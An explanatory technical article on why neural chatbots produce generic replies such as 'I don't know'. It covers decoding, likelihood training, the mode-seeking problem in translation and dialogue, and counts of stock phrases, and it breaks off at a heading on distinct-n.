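# Generic "safe" replies in neural dialogue models: why they arise and how to detect them

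## Generic replies and the models that gave them

A generic reply is one that would fit many different messages. The usual examples are "I don't know", "I'm sorry" and "I'm OK", and research papers also call such replies safe, dull, bland or universal. In the mid-2010s, generic replies became a well-known fault of neural chatbots, which learn to converse from large collections of human exchanges instead of following hand-written rules.

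Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, published a ranked list that shows the fault inside a single model. They trained the model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and sent it three everyday questions. For each question they ranked a long list of candidate replies by the score the model gave them. A selection:

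| Message | Near the top | Lower down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What are you doing? | I don't know. (−0.86); Nothing. (−1.06) | I'm going home. (−1.09); I'm talking to you. (−1.10) |
| What is your name? | I don't know. (−0.91); Oh, my god! (−0.97) | My name is Robert. (−1.55); My name is John. (−1.58) |
| How old are you? | I don't know. (−0.79); I'm fine. (−1.06) | Twenty-five. (−1.64); Five. (−1.66) |

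Each score is the average log-probability of the words in a reply. The model writes a reply word by word and gives each word a probability between 0 and 1. The logarithm of that probability is 0 for a certain word and falls further below 0 as the word gets less likely, so a score closer to zero means the reply's words were more probable on average. A score of −0.79 corresponds to a typical word probability of about 45%, and −1.64 to about 19%.

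The average is less informative about the reply as a whole. If "Twenty-five." counts as three units (the number, the full stop and a symbol that ends the reply), its total probability is about 0.7%. The total for "I don't know." is between 0.9% and 1.9%, depending on whether the model splits "don't" in two. Neither reply is likely in absolute terms, but "I don't know" only has to be more likely than any single age, which may help explain the ranking.

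Li and colleagues picked the lower-ranked replies in the list by hand, so the list shows that the model could produce sensible answers but not how many. The second-ranked reply, "I'm fine", does not answer "How old are you?", which shows that a stock phrase can suit thousands of messages and still fail to answer a particular one.

The model also gave generic replies beyond those three questions. When Li and colleagues ran it on test messages from film scripts, four replies made up 32% of its output: "Oh my god", "I don't know", "I don't know what you are talking about", and a reply that something was not a good idea. In the training subtitles, 0.45% of sentences contain "I don't know". The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap between them is very large. The model still gave reasonable answers to simple messages such as "How are you doing?", but its replies became duller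 as the messages grew more complex.

### How an encoder-decoder model writes a reply

The model behind the list is a sequence-to-sequence, or encoder-decoder, network. Its first half, the encoder, processes the message one word at a time, updating a long row of numbers called its hidden state. The hidden state after the last word serves as a summary of the whole message. Vinyals and Le (2015) call it the "thought vector" in *A Neural Conversational Model*.

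The decoder starts from this summary. It computes a score for every word in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program chooses a word, feeds it back into the decoder, and the decoder computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The vocabulary includes a special end symbol, and the reply is complete when the program chooses it. Stopping is therefore a prediction like any other, with its own probability. If $S$ is the message and $T$ the reply, made up of the words $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_N$ with the end symbol last, the probability of the whole reply is the product

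$$p(T|S) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}, S)$$

In this design, the message enters only once, at the start, and its influence fades as the reply grows. Many models therefore add attention, which lets the decoder look back at the message at each step and give more weight to the parts that matter most for the next word. Jiwei Li's Stanford dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), gives the standard account of both. Vinyals and Le, however, found that attention did not significantly help their conversational model predict subtitles.

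Likelihood training feeds the network each message in the data, followed by the reply a person gave. At each position in the reply, it adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model assigns to the true next word. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) gives the objective for translation as maximising the average of $\log p(T|S)$ over all training pairs, where $S$ is the source sentence and $T$ is its translation. The chatbots used the same objective, which has no term that rewards a reply for being interesting or specific to the message.

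### From probabilities to one reply

A trained model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and decoding is the procedure that uses those probabilities to choose one. Checking every reply is impractical. Vinyals and Le, for example, used a vocabulary of 100,000 words, which allows $10^{15}$ different three-word strings. The simplest shortcut is greedy search, which takes the most probable word at each step and never revisits earlier choices.

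*Beam Search Strategies for Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag and Al-Onaizan, 2017) describes a form of beam search in which the decoder writes from left to right and holds a fixed number of partial candidates. At each step it extends every candidate with possible next words, ranks the results and keeps the best. Suppose the message is "How old are you?" and the model gives the first word "I" a probability of 0.4, "Oh" 0.1 and "Twenty-five" 0.05 (the numbers are invented). A beam of two keeps "I" and "Oh" and drops "Twenty-five" after one step. A beam of 200 has room for it, so "Twenty-five." can reach the final ranking, as it did in the list above, but its rank there still depends on its probability.

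Whenever a candidate reaches the end symbol, the program moves it to a list of finished replies, the N-best list. Li and colleagues used a beam of 200 and a limit of 20 words per reply. Even a beam of 20 gave them lists of 173 candidates on average, because the program adds finished replies at every step. The top entry only approximates the mode, the most probable reply under the model, because the true mode may have begun with words that the beam dropped.

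Sampling instead draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, so a word with a 5% chance turns up about one time in twenty, and the same message can get different replies on different runs. A setting called temperature sharpens the probabilities before the draw (below 1) or flattens them (above 1). Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities together pass a chosen threshold, which excludes the unlikely words. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) describes the usual practice as beam search for tasks that tightly constrain the output, such as translation, and sampling for tasks that benefit from variety. The early chatbots mostly took their decoding method from translation.

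### Perplexity

The standard score for these models is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015), in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, define it for dialogue as

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N_W}\sum \log p(\text{word})\right)$$

where the sum runs over all $N_W$ words of the held-out conversations. It is the average log-probability from the ranked list with the sign flipped and the logarithm undone. A perplexity of 17 means that the model is as unsure of the next word, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 17. Lower is better. Vinyals and Le's network reached 17 on film subtitles, against 28 for a 5-gram model, an older technique that predicts each word from counts of short word sequences.

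Perplexity is computed only on the reference reply, the one a person gave in the data, and not on the replies the model would send, so it can improve while those replies stay dull. The best network that Serban and colleagues trained had a perplexity of 26.8 on film dialogue, about half that of their best word-counting model (53.3), but most of the replies that beam search found in it were still generic. Shang, Lu and Li (2015), in *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation*, rejected perplexity because it cannot properly measure whether a reply sounds natural or relates to the message.

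### From translation to neural chat

Chatbots gave stock replies before they used neural networks. ELIZA, the rule-based program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, searched the user's message for a keyword and rewrote the message by rule when it found one. When it found none, it fell back on a reply that Weizenbaum had deliberately made generic, or on a sentence from earlier in the conversation.

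The work that led to the neural models began with *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media* (Ritter, Cherry and Dolan, 2011), which treated replying as translation. A Twitter post was the source language and its reply was the target, and the training data came from about 1.3 million Twitter conversations. Standard translation software learned to repeat the post, because the same words often appear on both sides, and it answered a post about a soup that smelled gorgeous with "you smell gorgeous". Posts and replies also correspond less closely, word for word, than translations do. An alignment program matched an average of 1.7 words per pair, compared with 14 for French and English news sentences.

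After discouraging the parroting, Ritter and colleagues compared their translation system with several alternatives, using 200 posts per comparison and three paid judges per post. One alternative picked a random reply from those that occurred at least twice in the data, on the theory that common replies are general and something like "lol" might answer nearly any post. The judges preferred the translation system in 88% of cases. This is early evidence that people like tailored replies, though a well-chosen stock phrase would have been a stronger baseline than a random reply. The judges preferred the system to real human replies about 15% of the time.

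Neural versions followed in 2015, several within a few months. In *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015) used a network to re-rank the 1,000 best candidates from a translation system and from a search engine, taking into account the preceding turn of the conversation. Human judges preferred the result to the unaided systems by a few percentage points. Sordoni and colleagues noted that the outputs "tend to be generic or commonplace". The replies were also short, at about 9 words and punctuation marks compared with 11.5 for people, and the longer ones tended to contradict themselves or go off topic.

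Shang and colleagues let the network write the reply itself. Their data were 4.4 million pairs of posts and replies from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, with about 20 replies per post. Conversation differs from translation in that one message has many acceptable replies with quite different content, which is called the one-to-many property. For example, when one user posts about eating a fish sandwich, one reader objects that it is 11 in the morning, another thinks it sounds yummy and a third wants the name of the restaurant.

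Before training, Shang and colleagues removed trivial replies such as "wow". The models still tended towards general replies and rarely produced details such as names or dates. This had an advantage, because the search-based system used for comparison sometimes addressed the wrong person by name. Five labellers judged replies to 110 posts and rated 39.3% of the best model's replies suitable, 37.1% neutral and 23.6% unsuitable. Labellers could rate a general reply no higher than "neutral", but they also used that rating for replies that suit only one particular situation, so the neutral share doesn't measure how many replies were generic.

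Vinyals and Le trained one network on 62 million subtitle sentences and another on chats from a company's IT helpdesk. The subtitle model could give specific answers to simple factual questions, but when asked about the purpose of emotions, it replied "i don't know". Vinyals and Le listed "simple, short, sometimes unsatisfying answers" among its drawbacks. Helpdesk conversations follow a routine, and the helpdesk model's replies in the sample chats seem much more specific. For example, it asks which operating system the user has and what the error message is. These samples were selected, so they are only weak evidence that the narrower setting helped.

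Serban and colleagues were the first to discuss generic replies in detail. In their experiments, beam search mostly produced phrases like "I don't know" or "I'm sorry", but random samples from the same models contained a large variety of topic-specific words. As a remedy, Li and colleagues then proposed maximum mutual information (MMI), a rule that favours replies that are more probable given the message than they are in general. By 2018 the fault was known in the research literature as the "low-diversity problem", the term Jiang and de Rijke use in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018). *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) still listed it among the known failings of neural text generators.

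### What "safe" means here

Li and colleagues write that models assign high probability to "safe" responses, meaning replies that run little risk of being wrong. "I don't know" is hard to fault whatever the question, while "Twenty-five" is the wrong age for nearly everyone. A chatbot that declines to explain how to build a weapon is safe in a different sense, that of preventing harm. It refuses because of what the user asked for, and it should not give the same answer to a harmless request. The refusal may also use stock wording, but the wording is not the reason for it.

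An honest admission of ignorance is harder to tell from a generic reply, because the words can be identical. A person who says "I don't know" to a hard question will still answer an easy one, but the subtitle model ranked that sentence first when asked its name, its age and what it was doing, so the reply didn't show what the model could or couldn't answer. A single "I don't know" is therefore poor evidence of the fault, and detecting it takes replies to many different messages. A specific reply doesn't imply knowledge either. Vinyals and Le's model wrongly said that a spider has "three" legs, adding "i think".

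### The datasets

Five collections of conversation recur in this research, and their quirks affect the results.

- OpenSubtitles holds some 60 to 70 million lines of film subtitles. It does not mark who is speaking, so researchers usually treat each line as a reply to the one before, even where the same character is still talking or the scene has changed.
- Twitter data consists of public posts and the replies to them. Sordoni and colleagues collected 127 million three-turn exchanges from the summer of 2012 and filtered them down to 29 million; Li and colleagues trained on 23 million from an extended version of the set.
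- Cornell Movie-Dialogs is a much smaller set of exchanges from film scripts, which do name the speakers.
- DailyDialog contains short everyday conversations from websites for learners of English, and is cleaner and more formal than Twitter.
- PersonaChat comes from paid volunteers who chatted in pairs, each playing a character from a profile of a few sentences ("I have two dogs"), which gives a model something specific to talk about.

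## Why the most probable reply is a stock phrase

Suppose many people answer the message "What are you doing on Saturday?" Two hundred specific replies, such as "Seeing my sister" and "I work Saturdays", each make up 0.4% of the answers, and "I don't know" makes up 2%. The remaining 18% consists of 1,800 rarer replies at 0.01% each.

People in this population give one of the 200 specific replies 80% of the time and say "I don't know" only 2% of the time. "I don't know" is still the most probable reply, because it is five times as common as any other single reply.

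Suppose a model has learned this distribution perfectly. A program that always returns the most probable reply will answer "I don't know" every time, while one that samples from the distribution will give that answer one time in fifty, as people do. Both programs use the same model, so the difference comes only from decoding.

In the example, the stock phrase is the most probable reply because good answers vary more than non-answers do. Someone with plans can mention any of hundreds of them and word each one in several ways. "Seeing my sister", "I'm seeing my sister" and "My sister's coming over" are three separate strings, and each gets its own small share of the probability. People with no plans mostly use the same three words, so most of the probability of their replies falls on one string.

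A stock phrase can be the most probable reply even when it is uncommon. If the only alternatives are $N$ equally likely specific replies, the stock phrase becomes the mode once its share passes $1/(N+1)$. With 200 specific replies that is about 0.5%, and with a thousand it is about 0.1%. When a message has only a few usual answers, the stock phrase needs a much larger share, which fits Li and colleagues' remark that their baseline models handled simple messages but gave duller replies to complex ones.

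### How shared openings add up

The decoder chooses one word at a time, and the probability of a word is the combined probability of all the replies that continue with it, so replies that begin alike pool their probability.

Suppose 50 of the 200 specific replies begin with "I", and the other 150 begin with thirty other words, five replies to each. (The rare replies all begin with still other words.) "I" then collects 50 × 0.4% plus the 2% for "I don't know", or 22%, while each of the thirty other words has 2%. Suppose also that two of the 50 replies continue with "don't", for example "I don't have plans yet", and that the other 48 split evenly over 24 different second words. The most probable path is then:

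| Step | Most probable next word | Share of all replies that begin this way | Probability given the words so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | I | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | don't | 2.8% | 13% |
| 3 | know | 2.0% | 71% |
| 4 | (end of reply) | 2.0% | 100% |

Once the decoder has produced "I don't", few continuations are plausible, and "know" is by far the most likely. Jiang and de Rijke plotted the word probabilities in some generic replies from a real model and found that the highest probability rose with each step. They call this a "snowball effect" and read it as a symptom of over-confidence. The table shows that some growth of this kind will occur even in a model with no error. Such growth doesn't explain everything they saw, since one of their replies ended up repeating itself.

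Shared openings can also lead greedy search away from the stock phrase. Suppose twelve of the "I" replies in the example instead begin "I might" and then diverge. "I might" now has a probability of 4.8%, compared with 2.8% for "I don't", so greedy search chooses "might" and ends on a specific reply with a probability of 0.4%. Beam search with a width of two keeps both openings, compares the completed replies at 0.4% and 2%, and returns "I don't know". *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that greedy search can miss high-probability words that come after a lower-probability one. This is a defect in translation, but in the Saturday example it lets greedy search avoid the stock phrase.

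Li and colleagues observed the same pattern on Twitter data. They compared greedy search with a beam of 200 on one trained model, using distinct-1, the number of different words divided by the total number of words produced. Greedy search scored .032 and the beam .023, and for pairs of words the scores were .148 and .107. Greedy search also did slightly better on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a reply shares with human replies (4.51 against 4.31). Li and colleagues attributed the extra variety to search errors. This is one model and about 2,100 test messages, so I wouldn't read much into the size of the gap, but its direction fits the arithmetic, which implies that replies become less varied as the search gets better at finding the mode.

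### What likelihood training rewards

It is tempting to blame the training objective, since maximising the probability of the data sounds like a recipe for common phrases. The mathematics doesn't support this. Write $p(T|S)$ for the true share of each reply to a message and $q(T|S)$ for the probability that the model gives it. Likelihood training minimises the average of $-\log q(T|S)$ over the replies people really gave. This average is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

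$$-\sum_T p(T|S)\log q(T|S) = -\sum_T p(T|S)\log p(T|S) + \sum_T p(T|S)\log\frac{p(T|S)}{q(T|S)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the true replies, which does not depend on the model. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$ for every reply. So the loss is lowest when the model gives each reply a probability equal to its share of human replies.

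For the Saturday message, natural logarithms give these losses (each altered model rescales the other replies so that the total stays at 100%):

| Model | Probability of "I don't know" | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches people | 2% | 6.15 |
| Overuses the stock phrase | 50% | 6.75 |
| Avoids the stock phrase | 0.2% | 6.18 |

A model that gave "I don't know" all the probability would have an infinite loss, because people usually say something else. Likelihood training therefore penalizes overuse of the phrase. It also penalizes underuse, but very weakly. Cutting the phrase's probability by a factor of ten makes a specific reply the most probable one but raises the loss by only 0.03, so two models with almost identical losses can behave very differently under beam search.

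The matching result describes the best possible outcome of training. A real model has limited capacity and has usually seen a given message once or never, so it has to generalise from similar messages. Serban and colleagues suggested three reasons why their models produced generic replies:

- The data may have been too scarce, so that the models learned only the most frequent replies.
- Most of the words in the data were punctuation marks and pronouns. Every word counts equally in training, so these may have drowned out the signal from topic words.
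- The model saw only the two preceding turns, which may have been too little context.

The first two explanations describe a model that falls short of the best fit, which should affect samples as well as beam search. But Serban and colleagues' samples contained plenty of topic words and often kept to the topic, which counts against any strong version of either explanation. Lack of context, by contrast, would matter even with perfect training. If the model isn't given what the speakers know about each other, more replies are plausible, each gets a smaller share of the probability, and the stock phrase needs less probability to be the most likely reply.

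### The charge against $p(T|S)$

Li and colleagues' complaint concerns the rule for choosing a reply:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \log p(T|S)$$

A model that picks the most probable reply considers how likely each reply is given the message, but not how likely the message is given the reply. *Teaching Machines to Converse* illustrates this with "I don't know", which is a probable answer to most questions. Because it can follow almost anything, it is hard to guess the original question from it.

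Some more invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that "I don't know" makes up 0.5% of replies to all messages, and "Seeing my sister" makes up 0.002%. After the Saturday question their shares are 2% and 0.4%. So the question makes "I don't know" 4 times as likely as usual, and it makes "Seeing my sister" 200 times as likely. By Bayes' theorem the same ratios hold in the other direction:

$$\frac{p(S|T)}{p(S)} = \frac{p(T|S)}{p(T)}$$

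The question is much easier to guess from the reply "Seeing my sister" than from "I don't know". A rule that considers only the replies' probabilities, 0.4% and 2%, ignores this difference.

I think this criticism is right about how the program picks a reply. Li and colleagues also apply it to the training objective, writing that by optimising for likelihood the models come to assign high probability to "safe" replies. That version is weaker, because the trained distribution does depend on the message, as the factor of 200 shows. Their remedy, maximum mutual information, subtracts a multiple of $\log p(T)$ from the score, and they used it only to choose among replies from models that they had trained on likelihood in the usual way.

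There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the training objective caused the stock replies. If a model were trained on $\log p(T|S) - \log p(T)$, with $p(T)$ supplied by a separate, fixed language model, the subtracted term would not depend on the parameters being trained. The best parameters would therefore be the same as when training on $\log p(T|S)$ alone. The two criteria differ only when they are used to rank candidate replies to the same message.

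Li and colleagues considered sampling but preferred to find a proper objective and optimise it exactly "rather than cope with an inadequate one and add noise to it". In the Saturday example, sampling isn't noise in this sense, since it reproduces what people do. However, Cao and Clark (2017), in *Latent Variable Dialogue Models and their Diversity*, warn that sampling from the decoder can give incoherent output. In the example, 18% of samples come from the rare replies, and in a real model most of the mistakes would be among such low-probability replies.

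### From 0.45% to 32%

The arithmetic above predicts that beam search will amplify stock phrases, and Li and colleagues' subtitle experiment is consistent with this. "I don't know" occurs in 0.45% of the training sentences, yet four stock strings make up 32% of the model's replies.

It would be wrong to divide one figure by the other and report a seventyfold increase, for several reasons:

- The 0.45% covers every sentence that contains the words, including ones like "I don't know where he parked the car", which are not generic. The 32% covers replies that consist of a whole stock string.
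- Only two of the four strings contain "I don't know", and Li and colleagues don't give the training frequency of the other two.
- The training figure is an average over all subtitle lines, many of which answer nothing in particular. People presumably say "I don't know" more often in reply to questions.
- Li and colleagues tested on film scripts, not subtitles, and kept only pairs in which both the message and the reply were 6 to 18 words long.

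The length filter also means that counting the same four strings among the human replies in the test set wouldn't solve the problem. "I don't know" is too short to pass the filter, so it can't appear there as a complete reply. A fair comparison would need an unfiltered test set and exact matches for both the model and human replies.

Even so, I doubt that these differences account for most of the gap. The four strings would have to make up nearly a third of human replies to film dialogue, and the training figure gives no reason to expect a share close to that. The simple formula from earlier also shows that a rate like 0.45% is enough to make a phrase the most probable reply to any message with more than about 220 equally likely specific replies. Real replies aren't equally likely, so this is only a rough guide.

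### Wu and colleagues' split of the loss

In *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018) try to derive generic replies from the training loss. They start by contrasting dialogue with translation. A reply to "I would add Metropolis to the list" can be about the film's director, its background art or the book behind it, whereas the two French translations they list differ by a couple of words.

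They then split the loss for a reply into two parts. If $W$ is the set of words in the reply $T$, then

$$-\log p(T|S) = -\log p(W|S) - \log p(T|W,S)$$

The first term reflects how unlikely the model is to choose the right words, and the second reflects how unlikely it is to put them in the right order. This split is exact because a reply determines its own set of words, but the later steps depend on assumptions.

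Wu and colleagues assume that the words of a reply $W$ are independent of each other given the message $S$, so that $p(W|S)$ is a product of one probability per word. For a message with $K$ different replies in the data, they show that the best strategy is to give each word a probability in line with its frequency in those replies, which favours words like "I" and "film" over "director". They also show that the probability of any one reply has a ceiling that falls roughly as $1/K$. In translation $K$ is close to 1, so the ceiling hardly matters.

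The independence assumption is false for these models. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) illustrates what it would imply. "Thank you" can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, and a model that chose each word independently could not allow both without also allowing "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön". An encoder-decoder model avoids this by conditioning each word on the words before it.

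The derivation also contains a slip. When Wu and colleagues add up the $K$ replies, they count each word once, even if several replies contain it. This is correct only if the replies have no words in common, but the argument is about common words, which many replies share. If repeats are counted, the result about word frequencies does hold under independence, but it then only restates the matching property, that the model gives words the frequencies they have in the data.

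**Word ordering.** Here Wu and colleagues rewrite the second term using Bayes' theorem:

$$\log p(T|W,S) = \log p(T|W) + \log\frac{p(S|T)}{p(S|W)}$$

To simplify it, they use Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. With their constants, the 1,000 most common words make up about 69% of all text. They define a universal reply as one that uses only top-ranked words and for which the number of messages it answers grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. From this they argue that, for any set of words, universal replies take up nearly all of the probability. They conclude that training a specific reply's word order is "partially equivalent" to maximising $p(T|W)$, an ordinary language-model score that measures whether the order sounds right and does not depend on the message.

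The proof's weak point is its assumption that any reply made of top-ranked words answers a huge number of messages. "My sister is coming over for dinner" probably uses only common words, but it answers very few messages. The conclusion also matters less than it appears to, because the message can still influence which words are in $W$. Once the decoder has chosen "sister", "dinner" and "coming", it isn't a serious problem if grammar determines most of the order.

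The $1/K$ ceiling holds without the rest of the derivation. If a message has $K$ equally common replies, none of them can have a probability above $1/K$, which generalizes the Saturday example. This shows why each specific reply scores low, but not that likelihood training inflates the probability of generic ones.

Wu and colleagues also tested this experimentally, training models on about six million message–reply pairs from Douban, a Chinese social network. Three annotators rated replies to 100 messages and judged 27.0% of the plain model's replies to be relevant and informative. Choosing replies with maximum mutual information raised this to 28.2%. Adding a training-loss term that penalises the model when a random reply scores too close to the real one raised it to 36.4%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the root cause is training, not the search for a reply.

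I don't think this follows, because a change to training can push the stock phrase below the specific replies whether or not the original training was at fault. They also used a beam of 10 for the rated replies, where Li and colleagues used 200, so the mutual-information rule had fewer candidates to choose from. Their more persuasive result is that the extra training term reduced perplexity on held-out text from 110.0 to 85.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so the plain model can't have been near its lowest possible loss. A poor fit may therefore have been part of the problem, at least in that experiment.

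### What exact search found in translation

Beam search only approximates the mode, the model's most probable output. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) present a search method for translation models that is guaranteed to find the mode, though it is too slow for practical use. It starts with the score of the translation that beam search found and explores the alternatives one branch at a time. Each added word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. The program can therefore safely abandon a branch as soon as its score falls below that of the best complete translation so far.

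They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German:

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Empty translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end symbol. This was true of almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). The translation system worked only because beam search usually failed to find the most probable translation. A larger beam found it more often and produced worse, shorter translations.

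The empty translation is like "I don't know" in chat. It is a single fixed string available for every input, while the many good translations divide the rest of the probability between them. Stahlberg and Byrne forced exact search to produce translations of the same length as the human ones. On the roughly half of the test set where this was feasible, the results were slightly better than beam search (37.9 against 37.0 BLEU), so the most probable translation of a sensible length was fine.

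Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty translations as a serious error in the model. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) disagreed and put much of the blame on the search for the mode, also called MAP decoding. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 random samples for each input sentence. On held-out sentences from the training data, the samples resembled human translations in length and mostly in word choice, while beam search output was usually too short. Depending on the language pair, the samples included an empty translation for 7% to 29% of those sentences, and in those cases it appeared about once. So an output can be the mode and still have a probability of around one in a thousand.

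Eikema and Aziz also measured how thinly the models spread their probability. On average, the 1,000 samples together covered between 16% and 58% of it for the held-out sentences, but less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala text from outside the training domain. They conclude that the most probable output of such a distribution is "essentially arbitrary".

Plain sampling still produced worse translations than beam search in their results, as measured by METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation. Single samples averaged 25.9 on the held-out sentences and beam search averaged 29.4. The gap was wider on the test sets, at 22.4 against 28.6. The samples are good evidence of what the model has learned, but any one of them may not be good enough to send to a user.

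### Could a perfect model have a bad mode?

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that errors in the training data can make a bad string the most probable output. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally likely good translations, and in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples an error replaces the translation with one of 10 equally likely bad strings. Each good translation then has probability $(1-\epsilon)/20$ and each bad string has $\epsilon/10$. Each bad string is less probable than each good translation as long as $\epsilon$ is less than 1/3, so the data would have to be very poor before a bad string became the most probable output.

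For a scientific paper with $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, the same calculation gives a limit of about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model's most probable output must be a bad string, although a user who sampled from the model would practically never see it.

People say "I don't know" in real conversations, so a stock phrase would be the most probable reply even if the dataset contained no errors.

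Yoshida and colleagues then computed exact modes for several models. The mode was empty for 57.7% of inputs to a Chinese–English translation model and for 70.7% of prompts to LLaMA-7B, a general language model with seven billion parameters. The rates were lower for two versions of LLaMA trained further on instructions and conversations: 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco. For another 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output", which is close to a stock reply. LLaMA's non-empty modes mostly came from factual questions with a single answer, while the empty modes of Alpaca and Guanaco mostly came from open-ended requests.

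Other work has also found that this depends on how open the task is. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, trained the same type of network to translate and to correct grammar. A sentence with a grammatical mistake has few sensible corrections, and the most probable output, the mode, had 40% of the probability on average. Any beam larger than 10 found the mode every time, and quality didn't suffer. In translation, even a beam of 500 missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences, and English–German quality fell sharply with beams larger than 4. They didn't test dialogue, but it is presumably more open than translation because one message can have many different replies.

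There is good evidence that part of the problem in translation comes from the model. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) reports that the share of sentences whose most probable translation is empty fell sharply, in one setting almost to zero, when machine-made translation pairs were added to the training data and label smoothing was removed. Label smoothing takes a little of the target probability away from the correct next word and shares it among all the other words in the vocabulary. The end symbol is in the vocabulary, so it gets a share even at the first position, which sets a floor on the probability of an empty translation. With 10% shared among 32,000 entries, the floor is about three in a million. A 40-word translation whose words average 50% each has a probability of about one in a trillion, far below that floor. *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural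 Machine Translation* (2021) also links label smoothing to more empty strings.

This affects how far the translation results carry over to chat. Human translators almost never leave a sentence blank, so a model that fits its data well is unlikely to rank the blank first, and better training can remove most of the problem. In the chat example, 2% of people do say "I don't know" about their Saturday, so a model that fits well would still give that reply 2% probability without label smoothing. The translation experiments are strong evidence that the mode can be a very poor summary of what a model has learned, but weaker evidence about how much of a particular chatbot's blandness came from its decoding and how much from a poor fit.

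*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more general case against the most probable sequence, using an example that amounts to a biased coin. If outcome A has a probability of 80% at each step, the most probable sequence is A every time, but a long sequence will almost certainly have A about 80% of the time. The all-A sequence is extremely unlikely (about 2 in 10 billion for 100 steps) and completely predictable, so it carries almost no information. This explains well why long texts from beam search become flat and repetitive. I think it is less relevant to short replies, because the all-A sequence has a 41% chance over four steps, and "I don't know" is not much longer.

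For current models, the question has partly shifted from whether the most probable output is dull to whether it is correct. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared eight decoding methods on several families of open models, using six benchmarks that included mathematics, medicine and programming. Within a benchmark, more probable answers were more often correct, at least for models trained further after pretraining. But switching to a method or setting that produced more probable answers didn't reliably make the answers better, and probability was a poor guide to which of several answers to the same question was right.

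## Counting stock phrases and measuring word variety

The easiest way to check a chatbot for generic replies is to collect its answers to a few thousand different messages, then count the stock phrases and measure how varied the words are. These measures use only the replies, so they are quick to compute but can't show whether a reply answers the message.

### Stock phrases, repeated replies and length

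The most direct count needs a list of stock phrases:

$$\text{stock-phrase rate} = \frac{\text{replies that match a phrase on the list}}{\text{all replies}}$$

Li and colleagues got their figure of 32% for the subtitle model this way, with a list of four strings. The matching program should ignore capitals and punctuation and allow for small additions. In Li and colleagues' ranked list of replies to "What is your name?", "I don't know.", "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir." were listed separately.

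The list also has to suit the data. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, worked out which lines in DailyDialog draw the most varied replies. For each message $S$ they computed

$$H(S) = -\sum_i p(T_i|S)\log_2 p(T_i|S)$$

where $p(T_i|S)$ is the share of the message's occurrences that got the reply $T_i$. The result is 0 if a message always gets the same reply. "Yes." came top, with 7.06 bits over 173 occurrences (the maximum for 173 is 7.43), ahead of "thank you.", "why?" and "here you are." The top 20 does not include "I don't know", so a list copied from the subtitle experiments could miss much of what a model trained on DailyDialog tends to repeat. Csaky and colleagues also ran the calculation with the roles swapped, to find replies that follow many different messages, and used the results to filter the training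 data. An evaluator can use the same scores to draw up the list.

A low rate of stock phrases doesn't prove much, because a model can give the same non-answer in other words. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (Zhang, Galley and colleagues, 2018) lists "I haven't a clue", "I haven't the foggiest" and "I couldn't tell you" as examples. When Li and colleagues added a method that rewards candidate replies for differing from one another, the wording became more varied but the meaning did not.

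The share of repeated replies needs no list:

$$\text{repeat share} = 1 - \frac{\text{different replies}}{\text{all replies}}$$

Four copies of "I don't know" contain one distinct reply, so they give 1 − 1/4, or 75%. This count catches stock phrases that nobody thought to list. It misses near-duplicates such as "hi nancy. how are you doing?" and "hi alex. how are you doing?", which both occur in DailyDialog but count as different strings. People repeat themselves too, so the figure means little unless it is compared with the figure for human replies to the same messages.

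Mean length is the average number of words per reply. Csaky and colleagues trained a transformer whose DailyDialog replies averaged 8.6 words, while people's averaged 14.1. Short replies are often a symptom of generic output, but length alone is weak evidence. "I don't know what you are talking about" has eight words, and changing a single decoder setting can make every reply longer.

### Distinct-n

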